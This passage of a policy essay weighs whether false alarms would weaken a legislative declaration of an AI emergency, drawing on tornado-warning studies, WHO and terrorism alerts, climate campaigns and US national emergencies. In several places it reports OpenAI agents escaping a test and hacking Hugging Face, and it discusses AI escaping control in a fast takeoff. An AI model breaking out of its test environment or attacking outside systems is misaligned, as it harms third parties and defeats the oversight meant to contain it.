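| 0 | 5.0% | 67% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 51% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 21% |

The first false alarm does the most damage. It costs more than 15 percentage points, while the second costs about nine.

How much a false alarm matters depends on how sure people need to be before they act. A senator who would vote for emergency powers if a real emergency was more likely than not would narrowly still do so after one false alarm, but would refuse after two. If a senator would accept a cheap precaution at a 20% chance of a real emergency, even ten false alarms wouldn't change that. Shutting down a leading AI model is expensive, so many legislators would probably want to be fairly sure first, and one or two false alarms could change their votes.

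A first declaration can also make the next one more believable. If the hearings that followed persuaded people that an AI emergency was more likely than they had thought, p would rise. Credibility would still exceed 67% after one false alarm if the first declaration had raised p above about 17.5%.

A rise in p from 10% to 17.5% would be large for a vote with no visible consequences, given that 14 months of alarming news about AI barely changed the share of worried voters. Such a rise is more plausible among legislators, especially if a committee spent a year publishing evidence. But p could also fall if two quiet years convinced people that AI was safer than they had assumed. If p were 5%, one false alarm would leave credibility at 33%.

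### Which assumptions drive the result

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured p, h or f for AI declarations. The next table shows credibility after one false alarm, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Credibility after one false alarm |
|---|---|
| As above | 51% |
| The audience starts with ten times as much experience, or Beta(10,190) | 65% |
| Nine quiet periods without a declaration follow the false alarm | 60% |
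| Other evidence has already raised p to 50% | 90% |

The original example includes false alarms but leaves out the periods in which the legislature rightly said nothing. If the audience counted those too, 19 of them would completely undo one false alarm. That would take 38 years if a period is a two-year Congress or 19 months if it is a month, and the model does not determine which length is right.

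The last row matters most for a fast takeoff. If people could already see AI systems escaping control, they would hardly need a legislature to tell them, and an earlier false alarm would do little harm. It would do much more harm if only company staff and a few officials could see the danger, because the public would then have to rely on the declaration.

Audiences will also start from different values of f. A Republican voter who thinks Democrats would declare an AI emergency for electoral reasons might put f at 30% before any vote. For that voter, even the first declaration would have a credibility of only 25%.

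Another assumption is that voters would count a nonbinding vote and a statutory emergency as the same kind of trial. If they saw the two as different, perhaps because the labels differed, they might not hold the nonbinding vote against a later request for powers.

### Whether a warning about the future can be false

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. A declaration that advanced AI is an emergency may specify neither a place nor a time. If two years passed without a disaster, supporters could say that the danger was still coming and opponents could say that it had never existed, and the declaration's text might not show who was right.

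This vagueness protects sponsors from embarrassment. But if no number of uneventful years could show that a declaration was wrong, people would have little reason to treat it as a sign of the legislature's good judgement.

People don't apply the official definition strictly, however. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked members of the public to define a false alarm. More than 80% defined it as a predicted event that didn't happen. Of those, over three-quarters brought up blame without being asked. Some thought forecasters had been right to issue the warning anyway, while others described misinformation or even lying.

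Near misses can make a warning seem correct. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, most respondents considered a warning correct if the river reached a hazardous level or if it overflowed or broke through a levee. By a similar standard, people could consider an earlier warning about losing control of AI correct because of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, although nobody died.

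A declaration that led to effective safeguards could also look like a false alarm afterwards. Governments and companies spent years fixing the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, 99 out of 100 warnings will come to nothing, yet every one of them could be justified. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* makes this case and criticises people for denouncing anyone whose warning doesn't come true. One reply to the essay points out that the shepherd and the neighbours have different interests. For the shepherd, a wolf attack might be 100 times as bad as a warning, so it makes sense to shout when the chance of a wolf is 1%. For the neighbours, it might be only ten times as bad, so they would want the shepherd to wait until the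 chance was 10%.

The same conflict could easily arise between a senator who fears extinction and one who worries mainly about jobs in the AI industry. If the risk were between 1% and 10%, they could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the declaration was a false alarm.

### What happened after false tornado warnings

Researchers have studied this problem mainly with weather and other natural hazards. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes early experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. He found that each false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

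Tornadoes provide much larger tests because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are followed by no tornado, a share called the false alarm ratio. People who knew this would give the next warning about a 25% chance of being right. Many people take shelter anyway, which makes sense because going to a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being killed.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to estimate how false alarms affected tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004, holding other factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

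Simmons and Sutter's finding is a serious reason to worry about false alarms because it concerns deaths and injuries, the outcomes that matter. But they couldn't observe what people did when they heard a warning, and areas with many false alarms might differ in some other way that the regression didn't account for.

Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour by interviewing people within a month of a warning. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have sought information, protected property or taken shelter. This is consistent with false alarms making people less responsive, but the researchers urged "significant caution" until others had confirmed the result.

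About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of local false alarms as one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio didn't predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, and that perception didn't predict whether they acted. In the model above, people notice false alarms, raise their estimate of f and then trust the next warning less. The interviews connected false alarms to how people responded to warnings, but not through their estimates of f.

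### The contrary evidence

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in total in the south-eastern United States in summer 2016, and matched respondents' answers to their county's warning record. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

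Respondents estimated that 39% of local warnings were false, while the actual average in their counties was almost 90%. Their estimates were essentially uncorrelated with the true figures. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings also notice more false alarms.

When a tornado didn't come, survey respondents reported, on average, more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, than while a warning was in force. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44% said they would be more critical. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently expected to do both.

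These results are reassuring, but they don't cancel out the earlier ones. The false alarm ratio was 100% in the counties of about three in ten respondents and high in most of the others, and with so little variation, an effect would be hard to detect. Respondents also reported their own behaviour from memory. But Lim and colleagues had about five times as many respondents as Trainor and colleagues, so it would be wrong to dismiss their result.

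More recent work hasn't settled the disagreement. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings about hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting early action, but that openness from the responsible agency can help maintain trust. *Nautilus* quotes Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, who says false alarms have made some communities more vigilant and others less so. A dam siren in Carnation, Washington, went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor told the magazine that when he drove to the evacuation site, nobody else came.

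AI emergency declarations would probably be much rarer than tornado warnings. The average respondent in the 2016 surveys lived in a county that had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, whereas a legislature might declare an AI emergency once or twice in a decade. Most tornado research is therefore weak evidence about the first false alarm, which is the most damaging one under the formula. Hurricane evacuations are rarer, but the evidence on them is mixed. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports that field studies often find that the cry wolf effect contributes to residents' decisions not to evacuate. He also cites an analysis suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would leave again in a future emergency.

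### A laboratory test with salt and ice

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) directly controlled the number of false alarms in an experiment that LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. If the manager didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the penalty was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

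A computer aid advised most participants whether to salt. Depending on the group, it recommended salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. A control group received a temperature forecast without advice. After exclusions, 354 participants remained.

| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
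|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants' choices matched the advice no more often than the control group's would have by chance. Trust rose as false alarms became less common, but only by about half a point on the scale. Compliance was highest for aids between the most cautious and the most reluctant to warn. The most cautious aid warned on almost every night and had little influence. The most reluctant one missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and had no measurable influence.

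LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. This weakens the argument that a legislature should save the word "emergency" until it is certain. Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms, but the legislature could miss the emergency.

Giving participants the probability of freezing as well as the advice helped more than adjusting the threshold. It improved trust, compliance and the quality of decisions. A warm night after a 30% forecast didn't have to look like a mistake when participants knew the probability. Similarly, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* says compliance with volcano alerts falls most when people read them as yes-or-no predictions that repeatedly fail.

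The experiment had students decide whether to salt imaginary roads, so it is limited evidence about how senators would react. It also tested only high false alarm rates, between 53% and 68%, so it can't show how much participants would have trusted warnings with an almost perfect record.

Missed dangers affect trust differently from false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes an online experiment in which participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Nautilus reports that people bought less protection when forecasts gave frequent false alarms than when forecasts were more accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, people bought more protection, whether or not there was a warning, because they stopped trusting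 forecasts that a season would be safe.

A legislature that said nothing before an AI disaster could also lose the public's trust, but the public would probably then demand more protection, whereas after a false alarm it might demand less. For someone who cares mainly about preparing for a fast takeoff, a false alarm therefore has worse lasting effects, although a missed emergency could do far more immediate harm.

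### Whether earlier AI warnings cost credibility

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce convincing misinformation. It released a small version first, then larger ones. *How to Share Dangerous AI* describes the report on this "staged release" that OpenAI published six months after the announcement. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

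Critics accused OpenAI of hype at the time, and some still do. When OpenAI reported in 2026 that its agents had hacked another company, Thickstun recalled GPT-2 in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*. He argued that when OpenAI says its AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. He thinks OpenAI can therefore benefit from warning of danger whether or not the danger is real, which would mean a high f in the formula.

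His suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it fits this incident less well. Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems, and the independent evaluator METR later investigated what the agents had done.

GPT-2 is also hard to classify as simply a false alarm. The model did little known damage, so critics are right that OpenAI overestimated the immediate danger. But more capable models later made convincing fake text cheap to produce, which is a kind of misuse the company had warned about. OpenAI was also trying out a cautious way of releasing models, which can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. *GPT2, Five Years On* reproduces a passage by Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. He says that much of the difficulty in AI policy comes from different assumptions about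 how fast particular capabilities will progress, and he wants more people, including some linked to governments, to track them. Better tracking would at least make it easier to tell an early warning from a wrong one.

Two warnings in 2023 were much broader. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the laboratories didn't pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

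Some people think events disproved these warnings. In August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would leave its rivals behind, but the leading companies' models were performing at similar levels. Other critics see AI as one of many technologies that have caused panic, including trains and electricity.

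Defenders reply that people mostly feared crashes and other local dangers from trains, not human extinction, and that experts usually tried to calm the public. With AI, many of the leading experts are raising the alarm. Defenders also ask for an example of a credible person who wrongly predicted a catastrophe by a particular date. Neither 2023 text made such a prediction. The letter asked for a pause because of what more powerful systems might do, and the statement named no date or probability.

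That defence is mostly right about the texts, but an audience may judge the signatories by everything they have predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later signed the extinction statement, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. A forecast about jobs is different from a warning about extinction, but a sceptic could fairly count Hinton's forecast as evidence that experts expect AI to change things sooner than it does.

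Anthropic's announced halt and the British prime minister's warning about self-improving AI, both in 2026, have helped the defenders by making it harder to claim, as Sacks did, that the absence of a fast takeoff had settled the matter. Neither shows that AI will cause extinction, or that a six-month pause in 2023 would have made anyone safer.

Opinion polls show no sign that the earlier warnings made the public less worried. In May 2023, between the letter and the statement, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2026, the same pollster found almost the same figure, 62%, among registered voters. The questions and groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but a large drop in belief in the danger would probably have shown up.

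But these polls are closer to measuring p than f. Someone might believe AI is dangerous and still distrust a technology company or the Senate when it announces an emergency. People might also judge each institution on its own record, so GPT-2 would count against OpenAI but not Congress. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of respondents about GPT-2 and the 2023 warnings, then asking everyone how likely they would be to believe a Senate declaration. Without such a test, claims about how much past AI warnings have reduced credibility are mostly guesses.

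## What happened to official alarms that were used often or carried few powers

If false alarms make a word less effective, the damage should be visible where officials have sounded the same alarm for years. Four histories can help test this: the World Health Organization's emergency declarations, the colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States used from 2002 to 2011, the American campaign for a climate emergency, and the dozens of national emergencies that US presidents keep in force. All four have disappointed people who wanted a stronger response or a more careful use of the word. But people who fully believe an alarm may still not act on it, because they think acting would be too burdensome or because they lack the power.

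### The World Health Organization's alarm in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. The director-general makes the decision after consulting a committee of experts, and issues recommendations that governments don't have to follow. The declaration is therefore closer to a nonbinding vote than to a statutory emergency.

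The director-general declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. It did not recommend travel restrictions.

Most governments did little for weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later reviewed the response at the request of WHO's member states. Its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), calls the declaration the loudest alarm available to WHO's director-general and February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries began comprehensive measures. Many others started concerted action in March, when the virus was already spreading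 locally or hospitals were filling up.

Earlier alarms could have contributed to this. WHO had declared five such emergencies since 2009. The first was over swine flu, which turned out milder than feared, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money and unjustified fears. Two others, over polio (declared in 2014) and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were still in force when COVID-19 appeared. A health minister in a rich country could therefore have seen several of these emergencies declared without having to do much at home.

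The panel gives two other reasons for the lost month. Governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, "wait and see" seemed cheaper than acting. The first reason is compatible with overuse having weakened the alarm, since a minister who had learned to ignore WHO's declarations would also underestimate the threat. The second reason, cost, would have applied even if this had been WHO's first declaration.

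Differences between countries are more informative, because every government received the same alarm with the same history behind it. The panel examined 28 countries and found that those that acted early fared much better. Many of these early actors, especially in East and South-East Asia, had suffered from the SARS epidemic in 2003 and had since set up clear chains of command for outbreaks. Countries that had dealt with Ebola also drew on that experience. If repeated use had simply weakened the alarm, it's hard to see why it would have weakened less in Singapore than in Europe. But experience can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand also contained the virus aggressively, and SARS had barely affected it. The panel chose its countries to include the best, worst and middling outcomes, so they aren't a representative sample.

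The United States responded to the outbreak with a different measure from those the committee wanted. On 31 January, the Trump administration declared a public health emergency under American law and barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Widespread testing took much longer, and the president did not declare a national emergency until 13 March. The administration's choice looks more like reluctance to inconvenience voters than indifference to the alarm, because closing schools and businesses would affect voters more than a travel ban that fell mainly on foreigners.

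On 11 March, WHO began calling the outbreak a "pandemic". The regulations did not use that term, so it had no legal effect, but many governments introduced strict measures within days. They had much better reasons to act than the change of wording, since by then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries and Italy had already locked down. The familiar word may also have prompted action that the earlier technical phrase had not, as the panel mentions an apparent lack of understanding that WHO had already issued its highest alert.

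Governments nevertheless gave WHO another level of alarm. Since 19 September 2025, the director-general has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest alert level. The disease must be spreading widely between countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also require faster and better coordinated international action. Think Global Health connects the new level with the slow response to COVID-19 and the lack of an agreed definition of a pandemic.

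The amendments that introduced the new level give WHO no new powers, and the real challenge now is to put them into practice, according to Munoz Tellez (2025) in *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*. Governments can also refuse the amendments altogether. The United States started the process, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, but the second Trump administration rejected the result in July 2025.

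A higher alarm level could help by separating outbreaks that threaten every country from those in which mainly one region needs help. It could also make the older alarm less effective, because a government that wants to wait can now say that WHO has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the conditions for the older alarm by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. WHO's delay mattered, but governments lost far more time in the month after the declaration.

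### The colour-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration introduced a five-colour terrorism alert scale, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. Officials raised the national level from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for ten days to a month each time. They later raised it for particular sectors: finance in 2004, public transport in 2005 and aviation in 2006. None of the national alerts preceded a major attack in the United States, though an alert may have discouraged one.

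Then the level stopped changing, and Associated Press (2009) reported no change since 2006. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* pointed out that officials had never lowered the alert to green or blue, so yellow had become the default. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System Review* page still showed yellow for the country and orange for flights. Americans therefore experienced two kinds of overuse, first frequent alerts and then a constant one.

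A task force of 17 members, including Democrats, Republicans, police executives and security experts, reviewed the colour-coded Homeland Security Advisory System in 2009. It found indifference to the system "at its best" and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, as quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Some members wanted to abolish the colours. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that all of them agreed the system needed reforms to restore confidence if it survived. The task force also proposed reducing the five levels to three and defining them more clearly, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009).

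The review was not very independent. One of the task force's two leaders, Fran Townsend, had been President Bush's homeland security adviser. The other, William Webster, also chaired the council that received the report, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). But their criticism is more convincing because people so close to the system had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

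This is the best evidence in the four histories that people can stop listening to an official alarm, but it doesn't show that they stopped because earlier alerts had been false. The system had no staff dedicated to managing it in a crisis, and Security Debrief reproduces the task force's requests for criteria for issuing alerts and a procedure for giving the public the information they were based on. People who heard that the level was orange didn't learn what might happen or what to do about it, so they could have ignored even the first alert.

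Many people also suspected that the alerts were political. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, wrote in a 2009 memoir that colleagues had pressed him to raise the alert level just before the 2004 presidential election. He didn't raise it, but the story made earlier suspicions seem more reasonable. An AI emergency declaration could face the same suspicion if its sponsors held the vote shortly before an election.

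The alert was more useful to institutions that had procedures attached to it. *Truthdig* harshly criticized the public side but conceded that the federal government could use the system to trigger police protocols. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, the department raised the level to red for flights from Britain, and airports stopped passengers from carrying liquids on board. Passengers complied because they couldn't fly otherwise, whatever they thought of the colours. Enforceable orders depend much less on public belief than warnings do.

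In April 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new alerts describe a particular threat and recommend steps that people can take. They expire on a stated date unless the department extends them, which means no official has to decide to end them. Under the old system, an official who lowered the level would have been blamed if an attack followed, so the safest choice for the official was to leave it unchanged.

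The department may have overcorrected in trying to avoid false alarms. It set the standard for an alert so high that it had issued none by December 2015, even after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. It then added a milder "bulletin" for general trends.

### The campaign for an American climate emergency

Bernie Sanders, the leading senator behind the nonbinding AI emergency declaration, was also behind its closest American precedent. In July 2019, he and Representatives Earl Blumenauer and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a concurrent resolution to express the sense of Congress that a climate emergency existed and demanded a massive mobilisation. It stated that it did not declare a national emergency for the purposes of any law granting special powers. Neither chamber adopted the resolution.

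In February 2021, the same three members introduced a bill that would have required the president to declare a climate emergency under the National Emergencies Act. The sponsors' quick move from a statement to a binding proposal is at most weak evidence that symbolic steps lead to stronger ones, because they had probably wanted strong action all along, and the bill failed too. Since Congress never adopted the resolution, nobody can know whether it would have helped the bill or taken its place.

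Campaigners had more hope of persuading President Joe Biden to act alone. Many environmental groups and some lawmakers believed that a formal declaration would give him more freedom to set climate policy, according to Jacobson (2023), in *Joe Biden says he declared a national climate emergency, but he hasn’t*. For example, a declaration would have let him restrict crude oil exports or redirect some military construction money to clean energy projects.

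President Biden seemed closest to declaring a climate emergency in July 2022, after negotiations over a climate bill had collapsed in the Senate. About a week after he gave a major speech on climate change, senators revived the bill. It became the Inflation Reduction Act, with an estimated $370 billion for climate and renewable energy, and E&E News reports that its passage largely sidelined talk of an emergency declaration.

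Talk of a climate emergency declaration resumed in August 2023, when the Weather Channel asked Biden whether he would make one and he replied that "practically speaking" he already had (Bravender, 2023, *Biden says he ‘practically’ declared climate emergency*). The remark annoyed climate campaigners, according to a Guardian report republished by Mother Jones (2023). When PolitiFact (2023) asked for evidence, the White House pointed to the country's return to the Paris climate agreement, two large spending laws and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for renewable energy. PolitiFact rated his statement false. Biden left office in January 2025 without declaring an emergency.

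Biden answered by offering a very large climate law in place of a declaration. Opponents of symbolic votes fear the reverse, that a symbolic vote will take the place of a law. Few people who want an AI emergency declaration would complain if Congress ignored the declaration and passed a law of that size.

The campaign also provides very little evidence about whether repeated declarations lose their force, because there had been no earlier federal climate emergency. Hundreds of British and American councils had declared climate emergencies, but Biden had more pressing reasons not to declare one. Petrol prices reached a record in June 2022, so restricting the oil industry would have been risky before the midterm elections. The climate bill needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from a coal state. Also in June 2022, the Supreme Court limited federal power over emissions from power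 stations, which suggested that judges might not accept an ambitious use of emergency law either.

On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency for nearly the opposite purpose. His order called insufficient energy production and generation an "unusual and extraordinary threat". WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* noted that the United States was not facing a fuel shortage. According to Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, federal agencies have used the declaration to keep coal plants open and scale back environmental reviews, while the administration has tried to block wind power. Diamond works for a centre that develops environmental law and is plainly hostile to the policy, but blocking a source of energy is hard to reconcile with declaring a shortage. Trump extended the emergency in January 2026 without giving further reasons.

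Politicians who seldom use the word "emergency" can't stop their opponents from using it freely. One argument against declaring a climate emergency was that it would set a precedent for later presidents. Biden never declared one, but Trump still declared an energy emergency. Trump hardly needed Biden's example, since he had already used an emergency declaration for his border wall in 2019.

The day after he declared the energy emergency, Trump announced Stargate, a huge data centre project involving OpenAI, and said he would use emergency declarations to help get it built. He saw the emergency as the risk that the United States would build AI too slowly. Even if Congress avoids the word "emergency" to preserve its value, the president may still use it to speed up the technology that worries the declaration's supporters.

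### Dozens of national emergencies at once

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. According to its notes, 47 were clearly in force and 33 had ended. Seven more are hard to classify because they overlap with other declarations or show no renewal. The remaining four, including the 2009 swine flu declaration, were never formally ended or continued, though by law an emergency lapses after a year without renewal.

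Trump declared another national emergency on 26 August, over the security of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). That brings the total to about 48, if he has renewed those that came due since June. He had declared an emergency over the grid in May 2020. Biden suspended that order for 90 days, and neither president formally ended it, so it is one of the four whose status is unclear.

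The number of national emergencies has grown quickly. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in force on 1 February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*), and there were around 40 when Trump returned to office in January 2025 (Little, 2025). Different people made these counts and may classify doubtful cases differently, but that is unlikely to explain an increase of more than half in under eight years.

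Most of these emergencies block the property of foreign governments, armed groups or individuals, or restrict trade with them. The oldest dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. In September 2026, Trump renewed the post-September 11 emergency for the 25th year in a row, saying that "the terrorist threat continues". Each chamber of Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* says earlier reports found no evidence that Congress was doing this properly.

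National emergencies have expiry dates, as the newer terrorism alerts do, but the dates are much less effective. The president decides whether to renew an emergency and loses the powers if it lapses. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted by *Truthout*, wrote that it was "unthinkable" to let the authority for the financial sanctions that followed September 11 lapse. Officials gain no such powers by extending a terrorism alert. Expiry dates therefore seem to work best when whoever decides on renewal has little to gain from it or has to persuade somebody else.

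It is unclear how much of this the public has noticed, because no one seems to have surveyed Americans on how many emergencies they think are in force. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* asks whether the word "emergency" still means anything if a president can apply it to whatever he likes, but a journalist who counts emergencies isn't typical of the public. If most people have never heard of the emergencies over Belarus or Lebanon, those can't have made them distrust the next one.

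More than 30 other national emergencies were in force when Trump declared one over COVID-19 in March 2020, and Americans still changed their lives drastically within weeks. This is rough evidence that obscure emergencies don't stop people from responding to an obvious one. It doesn't show that the president's declaration was credible, because people were responding largely to the virus itself and to state governors' orders.

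Lawyers and judges pay closer attention. Diamond reports that in one year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the 1977 economic powers act as any recent predecessor had in an entire presidency. The data cover only executive orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency" or "emergencies", so they measure how often presidents use the word better than how many separate emergencies they declare, which is an advantage here.

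Some judges have become less willing to take the president's word. Chief Justice John Roberts echoed Justice Jackson's 1952 warning about emergency powers when he ruled against Trump's tariffs in February. A federal judge appointed by Trump blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon and called his reasons "simply untethered to facts". Diamond wants courts to examine more closely whether a claimed emergency is a pretext, through evidentiary hearings and wider access to government documents.

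If courts did this, a later president facing a real AI emergency might have to prove much more, and lose time doing so, because earlier presidents had exaggerated. But the courts' distrust would come from statutory emergencies, in which a president claims powers that somebody can challenge in court. A nonbinding vote contains no order for a judge to strike down, so it is less likely to provoke the same distrust. Judges may also be responding to particular weak legal arguments, and the government might have lost the tariff case even if presidents had declared only a handful of emergencies.

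Congress's failure to end old emergencies has a simpler explanation than fatigue. Members would usually have to override a veto to end one, and many of them support the sanctions that depend on it. A senator who wants to keep Iranian government property frozen has no reason to care that the emergency is decades old.

### What recurs in the four histories

The table compares what each alarm asked for with the evidence that repeated use had weakened it.

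| Alarm | What it asked people to do | Who could end it | Evidence that the word had worn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency | Governments should test, isolate patients and trace contacts, but could decline | WHO's director-general | Weak. Governments that heard the same alarm reacted very differently |
| Colour-coded alert | The public should be vigilant | The Department of Homeland Security | Moderate. The official review found indifference and distrust, but also poor design |
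| Climate emergency campaign | The president should use emergency powers | Nobody, since there was no federal declaration | None. Cost, votes and legal risk explain Biden's decision well enough |
| US national emergencies | Usually nothing, for most of the public | The president, or Congress if it could override a veto | Some among judges, unknown among the public |

The terrorism alert was the clearest failure. Its instructions were vague and gave people almost nothing to do, though police forces and airports with procedures could still use it. In January 2020, WHO's committee listed clear, sensible steps, but that wasn't enough, because governments thought the steps were expensive and many weren't ready to take them. A legislature that declared an AI emergency would face the same difficulty if it asked companies to pause development, which would cost them billions of dollars, before anyone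 had prepared a way to carry out the pause.

Alarms also tended to continue when nobody had a good reason to end them. The terror alert usually stayed at yellow, and the emergency over Iran has lasted 47 years. Suspicion of political motives is another recurring problem, and a more serious one for an AI declaration than repetition alone. The terror alert lost trust partly because people thought officials were using it to win votes, and the energy emergency draws the same criticism because its stated reason doesn't fit the policy.

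The four cases can't show how much an AI declaration would reduce the credibility of later ones. All are well known because something went wrong, and people are less likely to write about an alarm that everyone heeded. Their audiences ranged from health ministers to airline passengers. None was a nonbinding measure that a legislature had adopted, and there is no way to know how the same audiences would have reacted without the earlier alarms.

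These cases still weaken the more confident claims on both sides. Supporters can't assume that an official declaration of the highest level will lead to action, since WHO's didn't in most countries. Opponents want to save the word "emergency" for a real one, but presidents already use it dozens of times over. The evidence that alarms lose force with repeated or prolonged use comes from five national alerts in 16 months and from emergencies that presidents have renewed for decades, so it is a poor guide to what a single AI declaration would do.

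## Choosing the moment and the wording

A legislature can make its first AI emergency declaration only once, so sponsors have to decide when to use the word "emergency" and what to attach to it. Many people who want a vote soon believe there will be no time for one later.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general case for early decisions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Better AI might help with some of them, but others would come before it was available. If the events of a century were squeezed into a decade, they note, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

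In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, thinks now is the time to prepare for AI that improves itself, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

They all argue for preparation, which a declaration may or may not provide. The urgency of preparing depends on how fast AI is improving and how long lawmakers take to act.

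### How fast AI is improving

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by an agent's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

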